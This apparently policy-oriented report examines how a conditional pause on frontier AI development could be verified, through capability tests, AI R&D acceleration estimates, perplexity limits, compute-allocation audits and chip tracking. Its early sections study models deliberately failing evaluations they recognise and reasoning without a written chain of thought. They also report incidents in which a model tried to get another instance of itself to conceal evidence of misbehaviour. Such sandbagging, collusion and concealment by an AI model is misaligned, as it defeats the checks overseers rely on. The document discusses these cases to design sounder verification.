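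This method relies on the model writing down the thoughts that matter. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives reason to doubt that it will. The researchers tested OpenAI's later flagship on tasks it had to solve without writing out any reasoning. They put its 50% horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes, though the model had nearly exhausted their tasks and the true figure could be anywhere from eight minutes to an hour. Using data up to April 2026, they had predicted that such horizons could exceed seven minutes by 2028. Deciding to fail a test probably takes a person much less than 15 minutes of thought, so Astra may be able to do it without writing down its reasoning.

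The AI Futures Project's check is to fine-tune the model on the task and see whether its score jumps, which doesn't depend on the model's written reasoning. A model that lacks the skill should improve more slowly than one that is holding back. But a verifier can use this check only if it can fine-tune the model itself or trust the developer to do it.

Test recognition makes these problems worse. According to Rodriguez's account of the Astra tests, the model could tell about half the time that it was in a test, but the account does not show how often Astra changed its behaviour as a result. With a threshold of ten in 100, a model that can take over 16 percent of networks would escape the trigger by luck in only about 3 percent of evaluations. In the worst case, where it deliberately fails every test it recognises, recognising half of them would cut its success rate to 8 percent, and it would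 escape in about 72 percent of evaluations. The usual error bars don't capture this effect, because they describe only chance variation.

METR saw signs of the same thing in Sol, including a lot of reasoning about the evaluation environment. OpenAI also told METR about incidents in which the model tried to get another instance of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught these, since that suggested it would catch worse misbehaviour. But METR said it could become more concerned if future models misbehave less openly, because they might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks outsiders who test a model only just before release cannot tell whether this has happened without deep access to the company's internal systems.

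Each of these problems calls for a different kind of access:

| What could hide the ability | What the verifier needs |
|---|---|
| A poor harness or bad instructions | The developer's own tools, and advice from staff who use them |
| Too little computing | A budget close to what the developer's heaviest users spend |
| Refusals and other safeguards | A version without them |
| Deliberate underperformance | Full reasoning traces and a way to fine-tune the model |
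| Recognition of the test | Reasoning traces, and records of real use from which to build convincing tasks |
| An untested model inside the company | Internal checkpoints, with a list of the models in training |

OpenAI's list for the Sol evaluation covered several of these, but it did not include fine-tuning or any checkpoint before the final one. Some developers may be willing to give such access only to evaluators working on their premises.

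### When the trigger is faster AI research

Some proposals, including IFP's, tie the pause to the automation of AI research. A verifier then has to find out how much faster a company is improving its models by using AI to help build them. It can't simulate this as it might simulate a corporate network, and the company owns nearly all the data.

Anthropic measures itself against a twofold acceleration. In its public risk report of August, it put the speed-up from AI at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in a private version. Its central estimate there was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR read both versions and calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development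 amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This is a useful precedent because an outsider with access to private data disagreed with a developer about whether a threshold had been reached. However, the threshold was Anthropic's own, and no rival had promised to stop if Anthropic crossed it. METR published its view on 5 November, sixteen weeks after the date of the models, and Alder and Birch's verifier would have had time for two rounds of tests in that period.

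The review was part of a wider assessment, for which METR spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its staff. thezvi quotes the assessment's main results in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic combines its models' benchmark scores into an index, and METR compared how fast the index rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A trigger set at twice the earlier rate falls inside that interval, so here too, whether it has been reached depends on whether the estimate or its upper bound is used.

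The answer also depends on which models go into the index. The technical report for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 had given an acceleration of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic had not yet released. An outsider who tested only released models would have got the lower number, or might even have concluded that progress jumped once in the spring and then continued at its earlier pace.

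A third difficulty is deciding how much of the speed-up to attribute to AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, and attributes about 80 percent of it to AI, with a great deal of uncertainty. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. A trigger that counts all acceleration would then be nearly met, while one that counts only AI's contribution would be further from being met. Infobae also reports METR's doubts about the index. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

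To reproduce the 1.9, an outsider would need the benchmark scores and completion dates of every model, released or not, and the method for combining the scores. To check the cause, they would also need training compute records and some way of separating AI's help from everything else. Readers of the public report have only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details could show others how to go faster. That worry is reasonable, but because of the redactions, a rival deciding whether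 to pause would have to take METR's word.

Surveying staff is easier than testing models, but it gives a verifier much less information. In informal polls, Anthropic employees with access to its most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a staff survey, citing the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions. Even if employees' answers were accurate, progress wouldn't necessarily speed up by the same factor. If half of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments, and AI makes the other half 12 times as fast, the whole project goes only about 1.8 times as fast.

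Counting code has similar problems. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, concluded that coding agents alone must have more than doubled how much an Anthropic researcher gets done. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with his modelling. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that an earlier claim of a fourfold gain is very unlikely to be true if it means that AI is as valuable as having every employee do everything four times as fast.

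Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures how much of the company's AI research AI carries out. By the company's count, Claude "led" 26 percent of that research in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Anthropic's own models rated the projects. To reproduce the figure, an outside evaluator would need a random sample of the projects, the full records of who did what, and the rules for deciding when Claude leads. The evaluator could then have people rate the same projects without seeing Claude's ratings.

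The mix of tasks strongly affects a company's overall score, as OpenAI's figures show. Between March and October, its estimate of how often agents succeed at research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23 to 46 percent. In a breakdown by type of work, the agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models. If a company's tasks were split evenly between these two types, its overall score would be 52 percent. If a quarter were monitoring and three quarters coding, the same agents would score about 39 percent. A company near a trigger of 50 percent could therefore stay below it by giving its agents harder work, so the verifier would have to fix the mix in advance.

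### OpenAI's perplexity figures

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released a measure that depends much less on such choices. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the company's perplexity record since GPT-3.5. As a model processes a text, it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of one). Log-perplexity is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower value means the model predicts the text better.

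GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, a score of 0.99 means the model gave the correct token a typical probability of 37 percent. OpenAI's models began solving open problems in mathematics at a score of about 0.76, or 47 percent. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be.

He proposes that developers agree not to cross a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reach a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. This is close to a conditional pause, with the limit as the trigger and the milestone as the resumption condition. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he did not name a first limit or a date.

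Perplexity is attractive to a verifier because it requires no harness and no decision about cheating, and a company can measure it before turning the model into a product. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra calling perplexity a natural metric to create limits around.

But a perplexity limit covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. thezvi points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. In between, OpenAI taught its models to reason at length, which greatly increased what they could do. A perplexity limit would have missed nearly all of that increase. Pachocki himself lists this weakness and also notes that nobody knows the lowest possible score. As models approach it, a small improvement in the score may go with a large gain in ability.

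Log-perplexity is also hard to compare across companies, because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a file equally well, but one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 800. If the first has a log-perplexity of 0.80, the second has 1.00 and wrongly looks worse. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested measuring bits per byte instead, since the number of bytes in a file doesn't depend on the tokens. Microsoft avoided the problem for its own MAI-2 Base by using OpenAI's tokens and, with permission, OpenAI's test text. It reported a log-perplexity of 0.819, close to that of the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Two companies have therefore used the same measure, although each tested its own model.

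To make this measurement, an outsider would need the base model, the probability it assigns to each token, and a text that wasn't in its training data. OpenAI uses a snapshot of its own code as the text, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Publishing the text would let anyone repeat the measurement but would also let companies train on it, so the verifier would do better to keep its own secret text and run every company's model on it. That still wouldn't show why a score had improved. OpenAI's score, where lower is better, fell steeply in 2026, and the company attributes this mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, with automation playing a smaller part.

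### How far a test result carries

Evaluators themselves doubt that their tasks resemble real work closely enough. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reproduces METR researchers' list of the differences. Few of the tasks penalise a single mistake or require the model to conserve a scarce resource, and the environment usually stays the same unless the model changes it. Real companies have security staff who notice an intruder and respond, so a model that takes over ten of Alder's simulated networks might fail against every real company. The simulation might also underestimate a model that could succeed in reality with a person's help on the hard parts or a month to keep trying.

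A test that is a poor guide to the real world can still be a useful trigger if the companies leave a margin for error. In the earlier example, a model that could take over 16 percent of networks recognised half the tests and failed them on purpose, and a threshold of ten caught it in only 28 percent of evaluations. A threshold of five would catch it in about 91 percent, but would also cause more false alarms. A harmless model with a true success rate of 5 percent would trigger a pause in about 56 percent of evaluations instead of 3 percent. The companies might accept that if the first result led to a short halt and a second, more thorough test.

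The same approach works for time horizons. The upper bound for Sol under METR's standard method was about 3.5 times the estimate. If the companies believed the danger began at a 40-hour horizon, they could set the trigger at an estimate of about 11 hours. If horizons doubled every four months and the estimate was accurate, they would stop about seven months before they needed to.

A margin protects only against errors whose size the testers can estimate. If the model recognised nine tests in ten instead of half, even the threshold of five would catch it in only 2 percent of evaluations. Lowering the threshold further would soon trigger a pause for almost every model. The verifier has to find out how often a model recognises its tests, and how this changes its behaviour, before the companies can choose a sensible margin.

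## Evidence from compute records that restricted work has stopped

Seven days after the verifier announces that a model has reached the trigger, Alder and Birch must stop training any model beyond 10²⁶ FLOP. Testing models won't show whether Alder and Birch have stopped, since a model still in training may never reach the testers. But a large training run leaves records, because it uses thousands of chips for weeks and somebody has to pay for them. The United Nations says outsiders could verify the amount of compute and its allocation now or in the near future.

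### Two ways to count a training run

The verifier can estimate how much computation went into a model from the model itself or from the chips that trained it. The model count starts from the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. For each token of text, a computer does about two operations per parameter to predict the next token and about four more to work out how the parameters should change, so:

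training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³), or 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula includes only those parameters.

The chip count starts from the hardware:

training FLOP ≈ chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that chips achieve in practice. It is below 100 percent because chips spend some of the time waiting for data or for each other. If 20,000 chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second run at 40 percent utilisation for 3 × 10⁶ seconds (about 35 days), they do 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

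The two counts draw on different records. The numbers of parameters and tokens come from the researchers' files, while the numbers of chips and hours come from the data centre or from a cloud company's bills. If the counts agree, the verifier has some reason to believe both.

Suppose instead that the chip count comes to 4.8 × 10²⁵, twice the model count. There may be an innocent explanation, such as chips that ran at only 20 percent utilisation or crashes that forced Alder to repeat parts of the run. But the model may also be bigger than Alder declared, or the chips may have trained something else as well. The verifier can check the innocent explanations before accusing anyone, for example by looking for the error messages that crashes leave. If the model count is the higher one, the declared chips couldn't have done all the work at the speed the verifier assumed. Either Alder used chips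 it didn't list, or the declared chips ran faster, as many chips do when they use less precise arithmetic.

A small mismatch is weak evidence. If the verifier knows only that utilisation was between 35 and 45 percent, the compute estimated from chip use could be anywhere from 2.1 to 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations, an uncertainty of an eighth of the whole run in either direction.

The model count also leaves out a growing part of the work. After a model has learned to predict text, developers put it through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts many tasks and training reinforces whatever led to good attempts. Generating an attempt takes about two operations per parameter per token, even if the company discards the attempt. If Alder's model generates 10 trillion tokens of attempts and Alder trains it on one trillion of them, the generation takes 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the training takes 1.2 × 10²⁴.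 Applying the formula to the training tokens alone would miss more than three quarters of the total.

Generated training data causes a similar problem. If an older model with two trillion parameters generated two trillion of the new model's training tokens, that took 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third as much as the training run in the example. This may have happened months earlier in another data centre, so the chip count would also exclude it unless the verifier knew to look there. Alder and Birch's clause limits training to 10²⁶ FLOP "in total", and they would be wise to specify whether that total includes discarded attempts, generated data and failed runs.

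They also need to consider how fast a company can reach the limit. At the speed in the example, 20,000 chips would take 145 days to do 10²⁶ FLOP, and 100,000 chips would take 29 days. In the two weeks between reports, 100,000 chips could do 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly half the limit. A verifier that relied on the reports alone might not learn of a breach until most of the training was over.

Even with a perfect count, Alder could stay just below the 10²⁶ limit and keep building better models by improving its algorithms. The agreement therefore also caps capabilities research, and to check that cap the verifier has to know what all the other chips are doing.

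### A log of everything the chips do

Lifland's verified compute allocation disclosures (VCAD), which are still a proposal, would provide evidence from compute records that restricted work has stopped. In the most detailed version, by Dean and Larsen, the company logs its work, sorts it, publishes the totals and lets an outside auditor check them.

The log covers every workload, meaning every job that uses the company's chips. Each entry gives the type of chip, the time and the number of chip-hours. The other fields depend on the kind of work, as Dean and Larsen set out:

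| Kind of work | What else the log records |
|---|---|
| Research and development | Who owns the job, its code and datasets, the jobs and AI agents it started, and any agent that started it |
| Serving customers | The customer's account, the model, the number of tokens, the transcript, and whether the traffic feeds into training |
| Use of models inside the company | The account, the model, the number of tokens, the transcript, whether the output feeds into training, and any research jobs it launched |
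| Monitoring | Who owns the job, the model, the number of tokens, the transcript, and which workloads it was monitoring |

In Dean and Larsen's mock-up of the log, one researcher's job takes 96,000 hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips, compared with 0.4 hours for a customer's session. The entry for the researcher's job names the training script and the dataset. The log omits a transcript when the customer's contract forbids the company to keep one.

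The records include links between jobs because AI agents now start much of the work themselves. A conversation with an agent may use very little compute, but the agent may then launch a training job on thousands of chips. An auditor can follow the links to see who asked for that job and why.

Next the company converts its chip-hours into a common unit, because newer chips do more computation per hour. Dean and Larsen suggest equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. Suppose Alder uses 10,000 H100s for capabilities research and 10,000 newer chips, each counted as 2.5 H100s, for customers. Research then uses 50 percent of the chips but 29 percent of the weighted total. If Alder counted each newer chip as only 2 H100s, research's share would be 33 percent. No single weight is right for every job, because a newer chip may be much faster at arithmetic but have little more memory. The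 proposal therefore requires companies to publish their conversion ratios, and the verifier should make sure that the ratios don't change during a pause.

The company then uses an AI system and human reviewers to sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else. It also estimates idle compute, which includes spare chips, broken ones and new racks not yet in use.

The sorting depends on where capabilities research ends, and Dean and Larsen's wording varies. Their general definition includes research with any positive effect on capabilities, but their list of categories exempts research with "minimal" effects and applies a test of "significant" effects to the use of models inside the company. In their example of a company that has slowed down, 11 percent of compute goes to research outside the capabilities category. The strictest reading could move some or all of that into the category,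 making the company's capabilities share anywhere from 20 to 31 percent. An auditor can't enforce a 15 percent cap until the parties choose one of these wordings.

About every two weeks, the company would publish the shares, the method used to calculate them, an estimate of the error and any discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that it didn't count as capabilities research, with projects that used more compute more likely to be chosen. If a tenth of the compute used by all such projects really went to capabilities research, about 96 percent of reports would include at least one misclassified project. If a fiftieth did, about 45 percent would. Rivals could read the descriptions and object, although a short description written by the company may not reveal much.

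Dean and Larsen want companies to publish through a channel where false statements are punished. They would start with the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires of large developers, and move as soon as possible to financial disclosures or direct regulation. They expect the threat of liability to make companies check themselves, because a chief executive and a board will want to be very sure they aren't lying.

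Anthropic included the allocation of its compute in the measures it published in September, and said it would expect the figures to change if companies coordinated on pacing. In October it filed a prospectus for its share sale. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of the year, most of it on research and development, and estimates that less than a third of the spending went to serving customers. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, call the filing the first largely audited look into the company's finances, but complain that Anthropic has not filed its contracts to buy computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, or disclosed how much it pays each of them. A verifier would want both to work out how many chips Anthropic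 can use.

Spending figures are a rough check on what a company reports by other means, although dollars don't correspond exactly to chip-hours and "research and development" in a company's accounts includes safety research. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025 and $2.7 billion on running models for customers, which makes research about 60 percent of the combined amount. OpenAI's compute that year was split roughly evenly between research and serving customers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. If Alder had divided its spending as Anthropic did for years and then reported a research share of 15 percent, its bills and its revenue from customers should show the change.

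### Moving compute from research to customers

VCAD by itself slows nothing down. The second half of Dean and Larsen's plan is to move compute out of capabilities research, and their worked example shows where it would go:

| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer traffic that the company trains on | 2% | 1% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
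| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The top two rows together make up the capabilities share, which falls from about two thirds to a fifth.

Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay the explosion by a year. If the explosion would otherwise come in January 2028, progress under the cap would have to run at half its normal speed on average. That is plausible even though the cap would cut capabilities compute by more than three quarters, because researchers would drop their least promising experiments first and would still have all their existing methods. If the explosion were only six months away when the cap began, progress would have to run at a third of its normal speed to produce the same delay.

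The estimate also depends on how much the permitted work helps capabilities. When the AI Futures Project modelled an earlier version of the plan in August, it assumed that companies would use 70 percent of their compute for customers, 25 percent for published safety research and 5 percent for capabilities. It also assumed that the safety research would advance capabilities as much as using another 5 percent of compute for capabilities, which raised the effective capabilities share to 10 percent. At the same rate, the 11 percent for other research in the November example would add about two percentage points to the capabilities share.

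If a cap on capabilities research is a percentage of a developer's current compute, it rises as the developer adds compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew from the equivalent of 386,000 H100s in 2024 to 1.7 million in 2025. At that rate, a 15 percent cap would within a year allow about as much capabilities research as before the pause. Alder and Birch prevent this by calculating the cap from a fixed amount of compute.

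The AI Futures Project itself points out that a constant share causes most of its delay while models are still fairly weak, although extra time is worth more later, when the risks are greater and the models can help with safety research. Dean and Larsen would use the year to set up a more durable regime.

Blogger felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, proposes a different design that combines a hard cap on research compute, a progressive tax below it and a limit on single training runs as a backstop. The tax would need the same records as VCAD, but disputes would be less bitter because a small error in the records would only change how much tax a company owes. Under a cap alone, the same error could decide whether the company had kept its promise, for example if the records showed 15.1 percent instead of 14.9 under a 15 percent cap.

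A complete stop would be easier to check than either. The AI Futures Project's simplest option requires companies to use their compute only to serve customers and leave the rest idle. The auditor wouldn't have to decide whether a research job was about safety, because any research job would be a breach. However, this would also stop safety research that needs compute. Researchers could still find ways to run existing models more efficiently, and companies could use data they generated before the stop after it ended.

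### How an auditor could check the log

Lifland divides the audit into two tasks. The auditor must confirm that the compute it can see is allocated as the company claims, and that the company isn't using any other compute.

The auditor can begin checking the visible compute by comparing the log with a list of the company's chips. Suppose Alder has 100,000 chips, which provide 33.6 million chip-hours in two weeks. If the log accounts for 88 percent of these hours and Alder reports another 7 percent as idle, 5 percent are missing, equivalent to 5,000 chips running for the full two weeks. At the speed in the earlier example, those chips could do 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The gap may come from a broken logging program, but Alder has to explain it.

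The list has to include rented chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) stresses that the compute a developer uses is not the same as the compute it owns, and some developers rent most of what they use. For rented chips, the auditor would check the log against the cloud companies' records, which Alder doesn't control.

The auditor then draws entries at random and checks whether the code and dataset match the description, such as a safety experiment, whether the job started at the logged time, and what happened to the model it produced. If 1 percent of the entries are false, the chance that 300 random entries are all sound is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent, so an auditor who checks 300 entries has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false one.

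This assumes that auditors recognise every false entry they check. If they miss half of the false entries they check, the probability falls to 78 percent, and they need about 600 checks to bring it back to 95 percent. Misclassified research is particularly hard to recognise because the code may be exactly what the log describes, with only its purpose in dispute.

The auditor should also sample in proportion to compute, as Dean and Larsen do with their 30 project descriptions. A log may have millions of entries, most of them for small customer jobs, so checking 300 entries at random would almost certainly miss a single false entry for a large training run. If the auditor instead draws 300 chip-hours at random and looks up the job each one belongs to, a false entry that covers 1 percent of the chip-hours has the same 95 percent chance of turning up.

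An auditor who samples log entries cannot find a job that the company never logged, however many entries they check. Comparing the logs with the chip list can show that entries are missing, but only for chips on the list. Finding an undeclared facility requires evidence from outside the company's records.

Physical measurements could help the auditor check chips it knows about. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) examines whether the electric current that a chip draws fits the work its owner has declared. The check needs a reference for comparison, and the paper also considers what happens if that reference is incomplete or corrupt. This evidence would be valuable because it doesn't come from the company's software. A chip that Alder lists as idle, for example, shouldn't draw much current.

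The people who run the jobs can also provide evidence. The AI Futures Project suggests that if the government imposed harsh penalties, staff interviews and whistleblower protection might be enough to verify the compute allocation, though it would still prefer auditors with extensive access inside the company.

### How much cheating the records can withstand

Dean and Larsen concede that the basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown. Companies have little reason to distort their logs while disclosure is voluntary and has no consequences, but they have a strong reason to do so once permission to continue their most valuable research depends on those logs.

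Compute records may be weak evidence because the logs are incomplete, the company has misclassified work, or it relies on computing done by other firms. Dean and Larsen worry most about misclassified work and outside computing, because both can happen without anyone telling an outright lie. Staff who know that the capabilities share must stay below 15 percent will tend to see safety value in their own projects. They would therefore have each company state explicitly that it does neither, so that a company doing either would have made a false statement. Dean and Larsen also warn that executives may deceive the auditor, or that staff may conspire without the leadership knowing.

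With additional measures, they argue, an auditor could limit the error to about 6 percent even if the company is under heavy pressure to cheat. No company has yet tested this in a real pause. If the figure holds, and if it means 6 percent of all the company's compute, its usefulness depends on what the company promised.

Compute records are accurate enough to verify a large cut in research. Alder used 66 percent of its compute for capabilities research before the pause. If it now reports 15 percent, the true figure is at most 21 percent, and Birch can be sure that Alder has slowed down sharply. The 15 percent cap itself is harder to enforce, since 21 percent is 40 percent more research than the agreement allows. To be confident that Alder was within the cap, the verifier would need a reported figure of 9 percent or less.

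A 6 percent error is far too large for verifying a ban on large training runs. Six percent of the compute that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had in 2025 is equivalent to about 100,000 H100s. If a company could use all of them for one run at 40 percent utilisation, the run would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about four weeks. A company of that size could therefore train a forbidden model even if its audited report were accurate to within 6 percent. Alder and Birch's verifier needs other evidence for the ban, such as a check on every job above a certain size, wherever it runs.

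### Cost, secrecy and customers' privacy

The audit itself would cost little compared with the computing. If each check takes half a working day, 300 checks every two weeks would occupy 15 people full-time at each company. Even if the audit cost $50 million a year, that would be about 0.3 percent of Anthropic's annual compute spending, judging by the first half of 2026. The cost would be harder for a small developer to bear, but few small developers have enough chips to be covered by such an agreement.

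Giving up the research costs much more. At Anthropic's level of compute spending, the change in Dean and Larsen's example would move about $4 billion of computing away from capabilities research every six months. The AI Futures Project replies that companies can earn money from the freed compute by serving more customers. That would require enough demand to raise the share of compute serving customers to more than two and a half times its old level, and prices may fall if every company does the same. ChinaTalk addresses the worry that foreign rivals would catch up, arguing that a company that gives up a large share of its compute loses less ground than one might expect, because each step up in capability requires multiplicatively more compute.

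Companies' need for secrecy is a more serious objection. The log would reveal a company's research plan, because it would contain the names of datasets, the code for experiments and the amount of computing each one used. When Anthropic redacted much of METR's assessment, McCandlish gave commercial sensitivity as one reason, and the log would be more revealing than anything in that report. Dean and Larsen's design reduces the problem by showing the details only to the auditor. The public sees percentages and descriptions of projects outside capabilities research, where companies have the least to lose. A rival might still infer from the percentages when a large training run has begun, but a company could probably accept that if it received the same information about everyone else.

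The problem is harder to solve between governments. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* describes how, in 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Each inspection would have given some assurance but also a chance to spy, and neither number came from a technical expert. The article argues that AI presents the same difficulty, because each additional check may expose something valuable, while protecting secrets leaves more doubt. It suggests that chips might help by using cryptography to prove how their owner has used them without revealing the details of the training. Alder and Birch could use a calculation to agree on 300 checks, but Washington and Beijing would also have to decide how much to let each other see.

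Customers never agreed to let an auditor read their conversations. The log would hold transcripts for most of them, and a random sample would include medical questions and companies' unpublished plans. The account, model and token count usually show whether a job served a real customer, so in most cases the auditor wouldn't need the text. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* lists AI users' privacy first among the properties of its proposed system, but that system is only an early design.

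Customers whose contracts forbid the developer to keep transcripts are the best protected, but their traffic is the hardest to audit. An auditor who can't read it must rely on evidence that the customer exists, pays the normal price and has no arrangement to send its results back to the developer. Cloud companies hold some of that evidence. According to Strauss and O'Reilly, more than 40 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so an auditor of Anthropic would probably need the cooperation of all three.

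## Evidence that nothing has been left undeclared

An audit of Alder's records covers only the chips that Alder has listed. Undeclared work might be in a second data centre, a subsidiary with a different name, capacity rented through a middleman or a partner's building abroad, and an evaluator based at Alder's head office may never find it. Some of this capacity is already hard to trace. ChinaTalk counts computing power rented abroad as part of Chinese laboratories' capacity, and also mentions smuggled US chips.

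How complete the declarations must be depends on what Alder might hide. At the speed assumed for its earlier training run, 1,000 undeclared chips would take nearly eight years to reach the limit of 10²⁶ FLOP. A forbidden training run therefore needs a large site, which is hard to conceal. Research into better methods needs far fewer chips, so it would be easier to hide.

### How little a hidden research project needs

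*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could verify that people are obeying restrictions on AI research, especially in the countries that signed them. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. The paper leaves open which research to ban. It considers three kinds of violator: a state with a secret project, an established developer that generally obeys the law, and academics or small groups who continue the research out of conviction.

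Scher cites an analysis of the algorithmic improvements behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out around half of them with less computing capacity than eight H100 chips, or about 10²¹ FLOP in total, which eight such chips can perform in under four days. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size worldwide. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a hidden project to advance the frontier will eventually need more chips, which will make it easier to find.

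A secret project will also need people, and few have the skills. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of researchers matter, few enough for a verifier to track. Automation could remove this advantage, because AI systems are easy to copy and harder to detect than human researchers. Once they can do the research alone, a secret project needs only compute. But closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring people.

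The 28 mechanisms in the paper fall into four groups according to what they target.

| Target | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, international search warrants, sting operations |
| Declared organisations that could do banned research | 12 | AI review of code, resident auditors, research plans registered in advance, statements signed by several employees |
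| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training code, monitoring of what people ask models to do |
| The spread of models and know-how | 3 | Protecting model weights, algorithms and data from theft |

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to work best for finding covert projects. Inside declared organisations, the best methods would be automated, with AI systems reading the code, monitoring how models are used, and calling in a person only when something looked wrong. Scher also values checking every training run on the known chips for undeclared methods. A small secret laboratory may find a better algorithm, but it will want a big cluster to exploit it, and inspectors could spot the unfamiliar method there. This check fails if the secret site is big enough to do the training itself, and Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem.

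The ranking comes from informally weighing benefits and drawbacks, not from trials. Scher also warns that governments could misuse several of these tools for surveillance or political repression. Whistleblower channels carry little of that risk.

### Where outside evidence could come from

A verifier looking for an undeclared site can trace chips, electricity, data or people. Private evaluators could use some of this evidence, but collecting much of it requires the powers of a state.

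| Evidence | How ready it is | Could a private evaluator use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales and inventories | Sellers have records; a worldwide register is only a proposal | Only if sellers cooperate or the law makes them |
| Satellite images and power use | Available now | Images, yes; electricity records need the supplier's consent or a legal order |
| Taps on network cables | Designs | Only where the site's owner lets it install them |
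| Chips or software that prove what ran | Early products and prototypes | Only where the owner cooperates |
| Interviews | Available now | With staff of companies that agree; a state can compel others |
| Protected reporting by staff | Available now, where the law protects it | It can receive reports but cannot grant legal protection |

Chips are a good place to start because few companies make them. According to MIRI, US companies design the vast majority, TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all the processors, and ASML of the Netherlands is the only maker of a machine needed for the most advanced ones. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes that the leading producers hand over their production and sales records so that inspectors can subtract declared chips from the total. The remaining chips would be broken, in storage, resold or hidden.

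AI Frontiers is confident that this would work but gives no margin of error, and even a small error would matter. If the records covered five million chips and accounted for 99 percent of them, 50,000 would still be missing. Those chips could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about 58 days. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a worldwide register, a documented chain of custody for each chip and identity checks on anyone who buys computing power. An evaluator inside Alder could compare its invoices with its list but wouldn't see what an affiliate had bought under another name, though the seller might.

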